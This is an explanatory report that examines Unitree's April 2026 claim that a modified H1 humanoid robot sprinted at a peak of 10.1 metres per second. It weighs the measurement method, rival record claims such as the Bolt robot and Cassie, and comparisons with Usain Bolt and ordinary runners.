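# Unitree's April 2026 claim of a humanoid robot running speed record

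## What did Unitree claim in April 2026, and what does the video show?

On 11 April 2026, Unitree Robotics, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a video of a modified version of its H1 robot sprinting along an athletics track. The H1 is a humanoid about as tall as an adult man. Unitree said the robot reached a peak speed of 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour, or about 22 miles per hour) and called this a world record.

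The figure drew attention because it is close to the Jamaican sprinter Usain Bolt's average speed of 10.44 metres per second when he set the 100-metre world record of 9.58 seconds in Berlin in 2009. But Bolt's average covers the whole race, including the standing start, while Unitree's figure is a speed at one moment. Much of the confusion in the press coverage comes from comparing the two directly.

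### The wording of the claim

According to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint*, Unitree captioned the video "10 m/s!! Unitree Breaks the World Record Again" and added, "With the physique of an ordinary person, running at a world champion's speed." "Again" refers to earlier claims for the same model, beginning with the 3.3 metres per second that New Atlas reported when the H1 was new.

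The second sentence of the caption is less precise than the first. The description of an ordinary physique is based on a leg length of 0.8 metres and a weight of about 62 kilograms, neither of which is unusual for an adult. A "world champion's speed" is vaguer, since it could mean a champion's average speed over a race or their top speed, and 10 metres per second is close only to the average. The caption, as quoted by NDTV, compares the robot with champions and does not claim that it can outrun most people.

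Unitree repeated the claim in May in the prospectus for its planned share offering, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026). Unitree writes there that the H1 ran at more than 5 metres per second in 2025 and reached 10 in 2026, breaking the record for full-size humanoids each time. This statement omits the word "peak" and the warning about measurement error that came with the video. The prospectus also carries a notice that neither the securities regulator nor the stock exchange vouches for its accuracy. It therefore commits the company more firmly to the number without adding an outside check.

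### Who Unitree is

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree on 26 August 2016 with a registered capital of 100,000 yuan, and still controls it. The company began with four-legged robots. Its first commercial product, Laikago, grew out of a prototype Wang had built earlier, and four-legged robots still brought in 76% of core revenue in 2023. Unitree released its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023 and a smaller one, the G1, in 2024. By 2025 humanoids made up 52% of core revenue and four-legged robots 42%. Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year, the most of any maker. It had 516 employees at the end of 2025. The company has long promoted its robots' speed. Its prospectus lists two four-legged robots, the A1, which ran at 3.3 metres per second in 2020, and the Go1, which reached 4.7 in 2021, and describes the Go1's speed as a world record for robots of about its size.

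### On the track

TechEBlog's *Unitree H1 Humanoid Robot Sprinting Record 10m/s* notes that the robot in the video has no head and runs without cables or a support frame. It also says that a person filming from the side seems to be working harder than the robot. Gadgets & Wearables' *Unitree's 10.1 metres per second robot run sparks Usain Bolt comparisons* describes "rapid mechanical stepping" rather than a human sprinter's fluid stride. Notebookcheck's *It's getting close to Usain Bolt* says the movements look less athletic than those of the G1 playing basketball.

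The speed comes from a single reading of 10.1 metres per second, which Unitree recorded as the robot passed a timing device, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree H1 humanoid reaches 10 m/s sprint speed milestone*. Some headlines use that reading, while others use the figure of 10 from Unitree's caption.

Unitree added a note that the measurement might contain an error. Humanoid Guide and NDTV mention the note, but neither gives the size of the error or identifies the type of measuring device. The possible error matters more than the rounding, because an error of 5%, to take an arbitrary figure, would put the true speed anywhere between about 9.6 and 10.6 metres per second. TechEBlog reported a speed of 10 with "an error margin of up to 10.1", mistaking the second speed for a margin of error.

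Humanoid Guide's description suggests that the device measured the robot's speed at one fixed point. If so, "peak speed" means the speed at that point, not the highest speed in a continuous record of the run. The robot may have run slightly faster elsewhere on the track, and it may have held 10 metres per second for only a few strides.

The robot also fails to run straight. Notebookcheck and Gadgets & Wearables both call the drift slight, but heise online's *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint* says it would probably have led to disqualification in an official race. The drift does not make the speed reading wrong, but it suggests that the robot controlled its direction less well than its balance.

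Unitree gave no time for the 100 metres, although several outlets describe the run as a 100-metre sprint and CnTechPost's *Unitree robot hits 10 m/s to break world record* calls it a "100-meter sprint test". Without a time, nobody can work out the robot's average speed or say how long it took to get going. According to heise online, the start is the main difficulty for robots of this kind, because they must accelerate hard from a standstill while keeping the body stable.

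### The modified robot

The sprinter was a modified H1. *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second* (Wang, 2026) says the company removed the head and hand components to make the robot faster, while *Robotics success on track* (Cheng, 2026) says the robot lost its "head and arms". Wang's account is the better one to follow because it draws on the company's video and other reporters also say the hands were removed.

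By Unitree's own figures, the thigh and lower leg are each 40 centimetres long, for a total leg length of 0.8 metres. Hu (2026), in *China's Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality*, gives the weight as 62 kilograms for the modified version and 47 for the standard one, an increase of about a third. NDTV says the head was left off to save weight. It no doubt saved some, so Unitree must have added more than 15 kilograms elsewhere. Stronger motors are an obvious candidate. The robot on the track was therefore substantially different from the H1 that a laboratory can buy.

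Heise online lists five joints in each leg, a height of about 1.78 metres and a 0.863-kilowatt-hour battery. It notes that Unitree gave no exact specifications for the sprint version's components, so some of these figures may describe the ordinary H1. The height almost certainly does not describe the robot in the video, because New Atlas gives the standard H1's height as 1.805 metres, and removing the head would shorten it by much more than 2.5 centimetres.

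### Where the reports disagree

Sources disagree on when the video was released. CnTechPost dates the official announcement to 11 April, and Wang says the video came out on Saturday, the same day. Heise online says Sunday. The most likely explanation is that the video was uploaded to YouTube later, since Heise embedded the YouTube copy. Time zones can't explain the later date, because Germany is behind China. Unitree may have filmed the run before 11 April.

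Hu places the run at a test event for Beijing's humanoid half-marathon on 11 April, but seems to have merged two events. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend! Robot Runners Gear up with Night Training* (2026) describes the test event as a full rehearsal of the 21-kilometre course by more than 70 teams, on main roads and through parks, from the evening of 11 April into the early hours of the 12th. An H1 in a black "battle suit" ran there and briefly outpaced the electric vehicle accompanying it, but the city's account treats the 10 metres per second separately, as a speed the H1 had already reached "in testing". The video shows an athletics track, and Unitree released it on 11 April, when the rehearsal was not due to begin until the evening.

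Whether the robot ran autonomously is harder to settle. Heise online states that it ran "completely autonomously", with help from a depth camera and a 3D lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects. Notebookcheck more cautiously describes the sensors as "intended to help" the robot run autonomously. The sprint version has no head, which is where the standard H1 carries the equipment that images its surroundings, according to New Atlas. Unitree may have mounted sensors elsewhere on the sprint version, or the description of the sensors may come from the standard model.

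The robot almost certainly balanced and placed its feet by itself, because no operator could command every joint fast enough by hand. But a person with a remote control could have started the robot, stopped it and corrected its course. This practice is common enough that the Beijing half-marathon had a remote-controlled category. The robot's drift is consistent with either remote or autonomous steering. The reports support the conclusion that the robot ran untethered and kept itself upright, but they do not establish that it steered itself.

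### Peak speed and average speed

Bolt covered 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, an average of 10.44 metres per second. That time includes the start, when he was barely moving, so he must have run faster than the average later in the race. TechSpot gives his peak speed as 12.42 metres per second, or nearly 45 kilometres per hour.

The H1's reported peak of 10.1 metres per second is about 19% below Bolt's peak speed. It is only about 3% below his average of 10.44 metres per second, but comparing a peak with an average is a mistake. CnTechPost makes it by calling 10.44 metres per second the "human peak speed", while Heise online and Gadgets & Wearables distinguish Bolt's average from his peak.

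A peak speed also puts a floor under the possible race time. Suppose a runner speeds up steadily from rest to a top speed *v* over the first *d* metres, then holds *v* to the finish. During the first stretch the average speed is half of *v*, so that stretch takes 2*d*/*v* seconds. The remaining distance takes (100 − *d*)/*v* seconds. Together they give

*T* = (100 + *d*)/*v*.

A robot that accelerated to a top speed of 10.1 metres per second over the first 30 metres, then held that speed, would run 100 metres in about 12.9 seconds. If it accelerated over 50 metres, it would take about 14.9 seconds. These times are illustrations, not estimates of what the H1 did, because Unitree published nothing about its start. Even a robot already moving at 10.1 metres per second at the start line would need 9.90 seconds, about a third of a second more than Bolt took from a standing start.

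On 17 March, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing said that humanoid robots would be "a bit faster than Usain Bolt" by the middle of the year, which CnTechPost reports meant running 100 metres in under ten seconds. The April video did not yet vindicate him, though Zhou took it that way in *Unitree H1 sets 10ms global speed record*. To finish in under ten seconds, a robot with a top speed of 10.1 metres per second would have to reach that speed within the first metre.

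## Does the 10 m/s reading make it a world record?

The reading is a world record only in a loose sense. The H1's 10.1 metres per second was probably the highest speed anyone had reported for a humanoid robot running on the ground by April 2026. But Unitree measured the speed itself and cites no outside certification. Another Chinese team had announced 10 metres per second for a humanoid on a treadmill two months earlier.

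The claim of a record raises three separate questions: whether the robot reached the speed, whether any humanoid had already matched or beaten it, and whether an independent body certified the result. The fastest run may not have been certified, so a certified record can be much slower. The best-known certified sprint by a two-legged robot averaged only 4 metres per second.

### How a device measures a runner's speed

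Humanoid Guide calls Unitree's instrument a "timing device" and TechEBlog calls it a "speed sensor". Those descriptions would fit either light gates or a radar gun. Sprint coaches use both, and they are prone to different errors.

A light gate shines a beam across the track and records when a runner breaks it. Two gates a known distance apart measure speed as that distance divided by the time between the two breaks. If the gates are one metre apart, a runner at 10 metres per second takes a tenth of a second to pass between them. An error of one centimetre in the spacing, or one millisecond in the timing, then changes the result by 1%, which is the difference between 10 and 10.1 metres per second.

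A bigger problem is that different parts of the body may break the two beams. Suppose the chest breaks the first beam, and a knee 10 centimetres ahead of the chest breaks the second. The body has moved only 90 centimetres, but the device calculates the speed over a full metre and shows 11.1 metres per second instead of 10. If the knee breaks the first beam and the chest breaks the second, it shows 9.1. Placing the gates ten metres apart reduces this error to about 1%, but the result is then an average that could miss a short peak.

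A radar gun sends out microwaves and measures how far the frequency of the echo has shifted, which is the Doppler effect. The shift is

Δ*f* = 2*f* *v* cos *θ* / *c*,

where *f* is the transmitted frequency, *v* the runner's speed, *c* the speed of light and *θ* the angle between the beam and the direction of running. For a 24-gigahertz radar, a speed of 10 metres per second produces a shift of about 1,600 hertz. An ordinary radar gun assumes that the angle is zero, so a gun standing beside the track reads too low, by 1.5% at 10 degrees and by 6% at 20 degrees. If Unitree used a radar gun at an angle, this error would have worked against the robot.

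Moving legs can instead make the reading too high. A runner's foot stops each time it lands, so it has to travel much faster than the body during the rest of the stride to catch up. A radar gun that picks up the echo from a swinging leg instead of the trunk can show a speed well above the runner's. Continuous speed data from the run would show these false readings as spikes, but there is no way to detect them from a single number.

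### Checking the speed from video

Anyone with suitable footage can estimate the robot's speed without Unitree's instrument. A standard athletics track usually has painted marks at fixed distances. The marks for the men's 110-metre hurdles, for example, are 9.14 metres apart, and those for the women's 100-metre hurdles are 8.5 metres apart. If the footage shows the robot passing two of these marks, its average speed between them is the distance multiplied by the frame rate, divided by the number of frames it took to get from one to the other.

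The method can expose a gross exaggeration, but it can't distinguish 10 m/s from 10.1 m/s. In video shot at 30 frames per second, a robot covers 9.14 metres in 27.4 frames at 10 m/s and in 27.1 frames at 10.1 m/s. Miscounting by one frame shifts the result by almost 4%. Footage at 240 frames per second would reduce that error to about half a percent, if the camera recorded at that rate and the uploaded copy kept all the frames.

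Filming at an angle can also distort the timing, because the robot seems to reach a mark earlier or later than it does. In Unitree's video, the person filming moves too. A careful analyst would also check that nobody had sped up the footage, for instance by timing an object in free fall. At normal playback speed, an object dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land.

Heise online and Humanoid Guide repeat Unitree's figure without describing any check of this kind. Humanoid Guide adds that the industry still needs standardised tests and repeatable conditions.

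A speed of 10 metres per second is believable, because another humanoid, Tiangong Ultra, later averaged about 11.6. *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (Geo News, 2026) reports that it ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August 2026. That run does not confirm Unitree's reading, which came from a different robot four months earlier.

### A sprint that outsiders can check

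Engineers at Noetix Robotics, a Chinese humanoid maker, documented a slower run much better. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how they measured 100 metres on a standard athletics track with a tape, filmed the robot and timed it from the video frames' timestamps. The robot finished in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. The engineers published the timestamped frames so that others could verify the time.

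The engineers also disclosed that the sprinter weighed 60 kilograms instead of the usual 70, with the same motors and leg geometry. A smaller humanoid, 1.36 metres tall, took 22 seconds over the same distance. In a separate demonstration, the engineers commanded the robot to run at 6.5 metres per second, but they state that they did not measure its speed over the ground. This disclosure is useful because a robot does not always run at the commanded speed.

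The Noetix result also has weaknesses. If 14 seconds is rounded to the nearest second, the true average is between 6.9 and 7.4 metres per second, so 7.14 is more precise than the timing supports. The robot was commanded to run at 7.0 metres per second. If it had started from rest and then held exactly that speed, it would have needed more than 14.3 seconds. So it either ran faster than commanded, was already moving when the clock started, or took slightly longer than 14 seconds, and the paper does not specify which.

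But a reader can spot this problem only because Huang and colleagues gave the distance, the time and the command. Unitree's reading comes with no comparable details. A robot that averages 7.14 metres per second over a measured distance must also have had a peak speed at least that high.

### What Guinness certifies

The certified record that heise online cited in April is for the fastest 100 metres by a bipedal robot. Guinness World Records' *Fastest 100 m by a bipedal robot* lists the holder as Cassie, a pair of robotic legs built by the American company Agility Robotics. Cassie ran the distance in 24.73 seconds for a team from Oregon State University in Corvallis, Oregon, on 11 May 2022.

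Cassie had to start from standing, cross the finish line and return to standing without falling. Guinness says the title does not measure momentary top speed, and that a robot is not allowed to crash after running 100 metres. Stopping was the hardest part of the attempt, followed by starting. The neural network that controlled Cassie's running could not make it stand still, so the team used a second network for standing and had to work out exactly when to switch between them.

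Unitree published a peak speed but no time, so its claim could not enter this category, which ranks times in seconds. The modified H1 might still have been fast enough to take the title. Even if it had needed the entire 100 metres to accelerate steadily from rest to 10.1 metres per second, it would have finished in 19.8 seconds, almost five seconds faster than Cassie. It would then have had to stop without falling, which would have taken another 17 metres if it braked at 3 metres per second squared, a fairly gentle rate for a car. Unitree's claim does not cover stopping, the part of the task that gave the Oregon State team the most trouble.

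It is less clear whether Guinness has a separate title for a humanoid's top speed. Its page on Cassie mentions "other" titles for fast robots but doesn't list them. In 2024, Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are running even faster now* described 5.59 miles per hour (2.5 metres per second) as the previous Guinness record and credited it to Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics. If that is right, a relevant title existed at the time. But the article doesn't name the category or say when Atlas set the record, so it can't establish who holds such a title now.

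Science Times said that the H1 had broken the Guinness record that year with its speed of 3.3 metres per second. Popular Science called the same figure "self-reported", and Live Science's *Chinese scientists build world's fastest humanoid robot* attributes the record claim to Unitree. Science Times most likely mistook Unitree's claim to have beaten a Guinness mark for a new Guinness record.

Guinness certifies humanoids for other feats. Guinness World Records' *Longest journey walked by a humanoid robot* credits the Chinese company AgiBot with a walk of 106.286 kilometres in Shanghai in November 2025. Guinness World Records' *Record-breaking robots* (2025) includes a title as specific as the longest table-tennis rally with a robot. A humanoid maker could therefore realistically have sought outside certification in 2026, at least for some kinds of achievement.

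Human athletics has no official record for peak speed either. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, ratifies times over set distances and rejects sprint records run with a tailwind of more than 2 metres per second. It also limits equipment in advance. Marathon Handbook's *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt’s 100m World Record by 0.19* notes that track shoe soles can be at most 20 millimetres thick, and that nothing equivalent exists for a robot whose proportions can change between competitions. The phone maker Honor, for instance, lengthened the legs of its robot Lightning from 95 to 105 centimetres between two events. There was also no rule to stop Unitree from removing the H1's head and hands, or to determine whether it still counts as the same robot without them.

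### Humanoid speed marks before April 2026

The earlier marks are hard to rank because they mix peaks with averages and company videos with races. Hu also dates the standard H1's record of 3.3 metres per second to August 2025, which is well over a year too late. New Atlas reported the claim on 1 March 2024, the day Unitree released the video, and Live Science gives the same date. Hu may have confused the video with the World Humanoid Robot Games, which took place in Beijing in August 2025.

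Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres at those Games. New Scientist's *On your marks, get set, fall!* (2025) gives the winning time as 21.50 seconds, and many later reports repeat it. According to Heise online, the robot actually took 26.87 seconds and received a time credit for running autonomously. The official time is 80% of the actual time, to the hundredth of a second, which suggests that the organisers multiplied the actual time by 0.8. Only the actual time is valid for comparing speeds, and it gives an average of 3.7 metres per second, a little slower than Cassie three years earlier.

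The last record claim before Unitree's was for a humanoid called Bolt. HIC-ZJU (2026), an innovation centre of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, presented it as the first full-size humanoid to reach a peak speed of 10 metres per second.

| Date | Robot | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Cassie (legs only) | 100 m in 24.73 s; average 4.0 m/s | Certified by Guinness World Records |
| Before March 2024 | Atlas | 2.5 m/s | Guinness record, according to Popular Science |
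| March 2024 | H1 | 3.3 m/s | Unitree video |
| 2025 | H1 | More than 5 m/s | Unitree prospectus |
| August 2025 | Tiangong Ultra | 100 m in 26.87 s; average 3.7 m/s | Race in Beijing |
| February 2026 | Bolt | Peak of 10 m/s | Developers' treadmill video |
| April 2026 | H1, modified | Peak of 10.1 m/s | Unitree video on a track |

Unitree's first record claim, 3.3 metres per second in 2024, already depended on the choice of category. Cassie had by then averaged 4.0 over a full 100 metres, but Unitree claimed the record only for full-size humanoids. Live Science accepted the distinction because Cassie is little more than a pair of legs and a small drive module. The distinction is reasonable, but it applies less clearly to the modified H1 that ran in April 2026, which was somewhat closer to Cassie because it had no head or hands.

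Bolt, however, has the build of a full-size humanoid, at 1.75 metres and 75 kilograms. Its developers announced a speed of 10 metres per second on 2 February, more than two months before Unitree's video, and Unitree's caption gives the same figure. To call the H1's run a new record, Unitree has to rely on either the difference between a track and a treadmill or the difference between 10.1 and 10 metres per second.

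### What Bolt did

The Zhejiang University centre, the robotics start-up MirrorMe Technology and the welding-robot maker Kaierda built Bolt together, according to eHangzhou's *China unveils world's fastest full-size humanoid robot*. In the launch video, the robot competes with Wang Hongtao, who founded MirrorMe and heads the centre's humanoid institute.

TVB News' *Meet "Bolt* (2026) describes a custom-made treadmill whose speed rose from zero in steady steps. Wang began to wobble at 5 metres per second, while the robot kept running up to 10. Gong (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robot shatters world speed record with 10 m/s sprint*, says that the speedometer topped out at 10. HIC-ZJU states that the footage is in real time, but as with Unitree's video, this assurance comes from the robot's builders.

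Gong and Ngo (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robot sets 10 m/s speed record, nearing elite sprinters*, add that Bolt could in theory run 100 metres in exactly 10 seconds, but this ignores the time needed to accelerate from a standstill. A test on a treadmill that speeds up gradually is little evidence of how fast a robot can do that.

Some reports suggest that Bolt had also run outdoors, which would remove Unitree's best argument. Mugglehead's *Humanoid robot Bolt hits 10 metres per second in real-world test* says the robot reached its peak speed "during outdoor testing", and Electronics360's *Meet Bolt* (2026) repeats the developers' suggestion that Bolt was the first robot of its size to reach that speed outside the lab.

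There is little evidence for an outdoor run. Mugglehead describes only treadmill footage. Knutsson, in *World's fastest humanoid robot runs 22 MPH*, places the filmed run inside a controlled testing facility and uses "real-world" to mean that it wasn't a computer simulation. Stuff (2026) says that Bolt "remains confined to the lab (for now)". 江 (2026), in *10米/秒 全尺寸人形机器人Bolt诞生*, a report on the launch for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives the peak speed but doesn't mention an outdoor run, which would have been more impressive. Outlets rewriting one another probably changed "real-world testing" to "outside the lab" and then to "outdoors". Unless footage of an outdoor run turns up, Bolt's 10 metres per second is best treated as a treadmill speed.

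### What a treadmill changes

A robot running in place on a belt that moves steadily at 10 metres per second has to push against it much as it would push against the ground when running at that speed on a track. The laws of motion are the same in both cases, and the demands on the legs depend only on the body's speed relative to the surface. The feet have to swing forward just as fast, and each foot has just as little time on the surface to hold the body up. Staying in place therefore does not by itself allow a robot to run at 10 metres per second on a hard, steady belt if its motors are too weak to do so on a track.

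Air resistance is the clearest exception. A runner on a track pushes through the air at running speed, while a runner on a treadmill stays still in it. The drag force is

*F* = ½ *ρ* *C*A *v*²,

where *ρ* is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, and *C*A is the body's frontal area multiplied by a factor for its shape. Taking 0.5 square metres for an adult-sized body gives a force of about 30 newtons at 10 metres per second. Overcoming it takes 300 watts. This is a real saving for a robot on a treadmill, though the force is only about 4% of the weight of a 75-kilogram machine.

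Acceleration matters more for a sprint. On a track, the robot has to push itself up to speed within the length of the straight. On a treadmill, a motor brings the belt up to speed, and the operators can take as long as they like. The 62-kilogram H1 had to produce about 3,200 joules of kinetic energy before it reached the measuring device. A 75-kilogram robot like Bolt would need 3,750 joules to reach 10 metres per second on a track, but Bolt didn't have to produce that energy because it stayed in place on a treadmill.

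A treadmill's surface is also more predictable than a track's, because the same few metres of belt keep repeating, with no bends, joints or damp patches. The belt may be springier or harder than a track, which can help or hinder a robot depending on how engineers have tuned its legs. A treadmill also makes it easy to attach a power cable or a safety line, whereas the H1 ran untethered.

The treadmill is stricter about running straight. A robot that drifts sideways soon steps off the belt, whereas the H1 could drift across its lane and still get its reading. A robot that holds its position on the belt for long enough also shows that it can sustain its speed for more than a few strides.

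The speedometer also shows the speed of the belt, which matches the robot's speed only if the robot stays in place. A robot that slips back one metre over ten seconds is running 0.1 m/s slower than the belt, which is again the gap between 10.1 and 10 m/s. Each landing may also slow the belt briefly if the motor is not strong enough. The developers could easily check the belt's speed by marking it, measuring its length and timing its revolutions while the robot runs on it.

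### Is 10.1 more than 10?

Unitree could also argue that its robot was faster than Bolt by a tenth of a metre per second. This argument is weaker because Unitree itself warned of measurement error, and Bolt's figure is no more exact. In Gong's report, a photo caption gives Bolt's speed as "over 10 m/s", while the text gives 10 m/s.

Both instruments would have to be accurate to well under 1% for readings of 10.1 and 10 metres per second to show clearly which robot was faster. If each reading has a typical error of 2%, or 0.2 metres per second, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical error in the difference is about 0.28 metres per second. That is nearly three times the difference itself, and the chance that the H1 was faster would be about 64%. The true errors are unknown, so that percentage is only an illustration.

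The stronger argument for a record is that the H1 ran on a track. It accelerated under its own power, pushed through the air and stayed upright on an ordinary running surface, and there is no good evidence that any humanoid had reached 10 metres per second that way before. In April 2026, Unitree could fairly have claimed the "fastest reported speed for a humanoid on a running track". Its prospectus instead claims the record for full-size humanoids in general, but Bolt had at least equalled that speed in February.

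## Could this robot outrun most people?

The H1 could probably outrun most people over 100 metres. Almost nobody except trained sprinters ever reaches 10 metres per second, and a robot that reached and held that speed would beat most young men and nearly all young women, even after a poor start. An ordinary adult might well win over 20 metres, where acceleration matters more, but Unitree published nothing about how quickly the H1 accelerates.

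### How fast people run

The largest set of measurements comes from China's national fitness test for students. In *Physical Fitness Index and body mass index*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 1.3 million undergraduates aged 18 to 24 in Jiangsu province. Staff timed the students over 50 metres with stopwatches. The men averaged 7.56 seconds and the women 9.31, or 6.6 and 5.4 metres per second including the start. These averages are probably slightly faster than those of the whole age group, because they leave out students who were ill or disabled or did not want to take the test. *Associations of healthy lifestyles and physical education enjoyment with physical fitness* reports slightly faster times for Chinese medical students, at 7.30 seconds for men and 9.00 for women.

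An average over 50 metres understates a runner's top speed. Goto, Ogawa and colleagues (2021) came closer to measuring it in *Spatiotemporal inflection points in human running*. They filmed 80 young adults, who each ran 30 times at speeds from a slow jog to a full sprint and could build up speed before the measured stretch. The paper reports one running speed for each group both in metres per second and as a percentage of top speed. Dividing the first by the second gives average top speeds of about 9.1 metres per second for sprinters, 8.0 for distance runners, 7.5 for athletes from other sports and 6.6 for people who did no regular sport. The paper's text gives a higher figure for sprinters, "around 10".

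In *‘Whip from the hip’*, Clark, Meng and Stearne (2020) tested 20 men and 20 women, ranging from recreational exercisers to competitive track athletes. The fastest of them ran at 10.0 metres per second.

Even national-team athletes mostly fall short of that. In *Sprint mechanical variables in elite athletes*, Haugen, Breitschädel and Seiler (2019) collected data on 40-metre sprints by 666 members of Norwegian national teams. Most of them were close to their top speed between 30 and 40 metres, since team-sport athletes usually peak after 30 to 40 metres. Sprinters are still speeding up at that point, so their speeds over this stretch are a little below their top speeds.

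| Group | Speed (m/s) | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults who did no regular sport | 6.6 | 20 m stretch after a run-up |
| Norwegian women footballers | 7.8 | 30–40 m from the start |
| Young distance runners | 8.0 | 30 m stretch after a run-up |
| Norwegian men footballers | 8.9 | 30–40 m from the start |
| Norwegian women sprinters | 8.9 | 30–40 m from the start |
| Norwegian men sprinters | 9.6 | 30–40 m from the start |
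| Modified H1 | 10.1 | Single reading |

Trained sprinters are the only group who normally reach 10 metres per second. *Relationship between anthropometric and kinematic measures to practice velocity* cites earlier tests in which groups of male sprinters had average top speeds of 9.33 to 10.84 metres per second, and groups of women 8.88 to 9.73. The H1's reading would fall within the men's range, but the world's fastest women exceed 11 metres per second, according to *On the Existence of Step-To-Step Breakpoint Transitions in Accelerated Sprinting*.

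Most adults are older than the people in these tests, and therefore slower. *Aging induces a step-like change in the motor ability structure of athletes* gives average 100-metre speeds for record holders in nine age groups. The average falls from 9.13 metres per second (about 11.0 seconds) at ages 20 to 34 to 7.85 (about 12.7 seconds) in the early fifties and 6.78 (about 14.7 seconds) in the early seventies. In *Age-Related Changes of Sprint Kinematics*, a study of races by athletes aged 30 to 89, men were faster than women, but the decline with age did not differ significantly between the sexes.

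### Bolt's own top speed

A fair comparison sets the H1's peak speed against Usain Bolt's peak, not his average. Researchers have much better data on Bolt's run than on the robot's. In Berlin, a team behind the start line aimed a laser at the sprinters' lower backs and recorded their distance 100 times a second. From those data, Štuhec, Planjšek and colleagues (2023), in *Multicomponent Velocity Measurement for Linear Sprinting*, calculated that Bolt peaked at 12.32 metres per second, about 52 metres into the race. He was already running at 11.1 metres per second after 24 metres, faster than the only reading Unitree has given for the H1.

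The slightly higher peak of 12.42 metres per second that TechSpot reported seems to be an average as well. *The Training and Development of Elite Sprint Performance* lists Bolt's split from 60 to 80 metres as 1.61 seconds, which works out to 12.42 metres per second. An average can't be higher than the true peak, so the laser analysis and the split times disagree by about 1%, too little to affect the comparison with the H1.

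### A race against an ordinary adult

Top speed decides a long sprint, but acceleration decides a short one. Sports scientists commonly describe a sprint from a standing start with the curve

*v*(*t*) = *V*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)),

where *v* is the speed at time *t*, *V* is the runner's top speed and *T* is a time constant. As *Effects of the Flying Start on Estimated Short Sprint Profiles* explains, *T* is the time the runner needs to reach 63.2% of top speed. It also equals the top speed divided by the acceleration at the very start, so a small *T* means a quick getaway.

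*T* varies little between people. Clark and Ryan (2022), in *Hip Torque Is a Mechanistic Link Between Sprint Acceleration and Maximum Velocity*, calculated values between 0.94 and 1.29 seconds for a range of typical human sprinting movements. Faster athletes have a higher top speed but also accelerate harder, so *T*, the ratio of the two, stays near one second.

Adding up the speed over time gives the distance covered:

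*x*(*t*) = *V*[*t* − *T*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))].

After a few multiples of *T* the exponential term almost vanishes and the distance is close to *V*(*t* − *T*). The time for 100 metres is then about

100/*V* + *T*.

*T* is roughly the time a runner loses by starting from rest. Bolt's race fits reasonably well. He took 9.43 seconds, excluding his reaction time of 0.146 seconds, and 100 metres at 12.32 metres per second takes 8.12 seconds, so *T* is about 1.3 seconds.

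For the H1, *V* can be set to 10.1 metres per second, but *T* has to be assumed. If *T* is 1.3 seconds, the robot starts about as well as a person, with an initial acceleration of 7.8 metres per second squared. If *T* is 3 seconds, which is a guess at a slow start, the initial acceleration is 3.4 metres per second squared. The ordinary adult in this example has a top speed of 7 metres per second and a *T* of 1.1 seconds.

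| Distance | Ordinary adult | H1 with a quick start (assumed *T* = 1.3 s) | H1 with a slow start (assumed *T* = 3 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 3.93 s | 3.17 s | 4.25 s |
| 50 m | 8.24 s | 6.24 s | 7.72 s |
| 100 m | 15.39 s | 11.20 s | 12.86 s |

With the slow start, the adult passes the 20-metre mark first, about two and a half metres ahead of the robot. The robot draws level after roughly 34 metres, six seconds into the race, and wins the 100 metres by almost 18 metres. If the robot also started a second after the person, it would catch up only at about 63 metres but still win.

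Judging by the student times, whether the robot could outrun most people depends greatly on the distance. Yin and colleagues report standard deviations (a measure of spread around the average) of 0.70 seconds for men and 0.80 for women. If the times follow a bell curve, an H1 with the slow start would beat about 98% of the women over 50 metres but only about 41% of the men. The average male student would beat it by a sixth of a second. With the quick start, it would beat about 97% of the men.

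The slow start matters less over 100 metres. If every student had a *T* of 1.1 and none of them tired, the slow-starting H1 would beat about 80% of the men and more than 99% of the women. Students do tire over 100 metres, which would help the robot. But the stopwatch times probably include the students' reactions to the start command, while the robot's modelled times include no delay.

Fit young men could still outrun it. Maćkała, Fostiak and Kowalski (2015), in *Selected Determinants of Acceleration in the 100m Sprint*, timed 11 active male students at an average of 12.20 seconds from starting blocks, and 11 competitive sprinters at 10.96. The students would beat the slow-starting H1 by more than half a second, and the sprinters would beat even the quick-starting one by about a quarter of a second.

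An error in Unitree's speed reading would change these results less than the uncertainty about the robot's start. If the true top speed were 9.6 metres per second, the robot would need about half a second longer to run 100 metres, while switching from the quick start to the slow one adds 1.7 seconds. The bigger risk to these estimates is that the H1 may not hold its top speed to the finish, as they assume.

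### How a robot's sprint differs from a person's

Reuters compared Tiangong Ultra's races in August 2026 with Bolt's run in Berlin, in a report carried by AsiaOne. The robot's start was as poor as the model's pessimistic case. It stood upright instead of crouching in blocks, and in its first run under Bolt's record it stayed still for almost a second, apparently because it failed to register the signal. Iain Hunter, who studies sprinting at Brigham Young University, estimated that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds before the robot. Hunter also thinks robots could get much faster if they could use starting blocks.

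The robot compensated for its shorter steps by taking them faster. Bolt took 41 steps in 9.58 seconds, or 4.3 per second. Štuhec and colleagues give a slightly higher cadence of 4.47, probably because they averaged the individual steps and left out his reaction time. Tiangong Ultra appeared to take more than 50 steps in that first run, which lasted 9.39 seconds according to Reuters. Its cadence was therefore at least 5.3 steps per second, and its average step was shorter than two metres, compared with 2.44 for Bolt. If the clock was already running while the robot stood still, it took those steps in about 8.4 seconds, at a cadence of nearly 6.

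Bolt is a slightly misleading comparison here because he was unusually tall and took unusually long steps. *A Kinematics Analysis Of Three Best 100 M Performances Ever* (Maćkała and Mero, 2013) reports that the other finalists in Berlin took about 45 steps on average. At their average time of 9.91 seconds, that is still only 4.5 steps per second.

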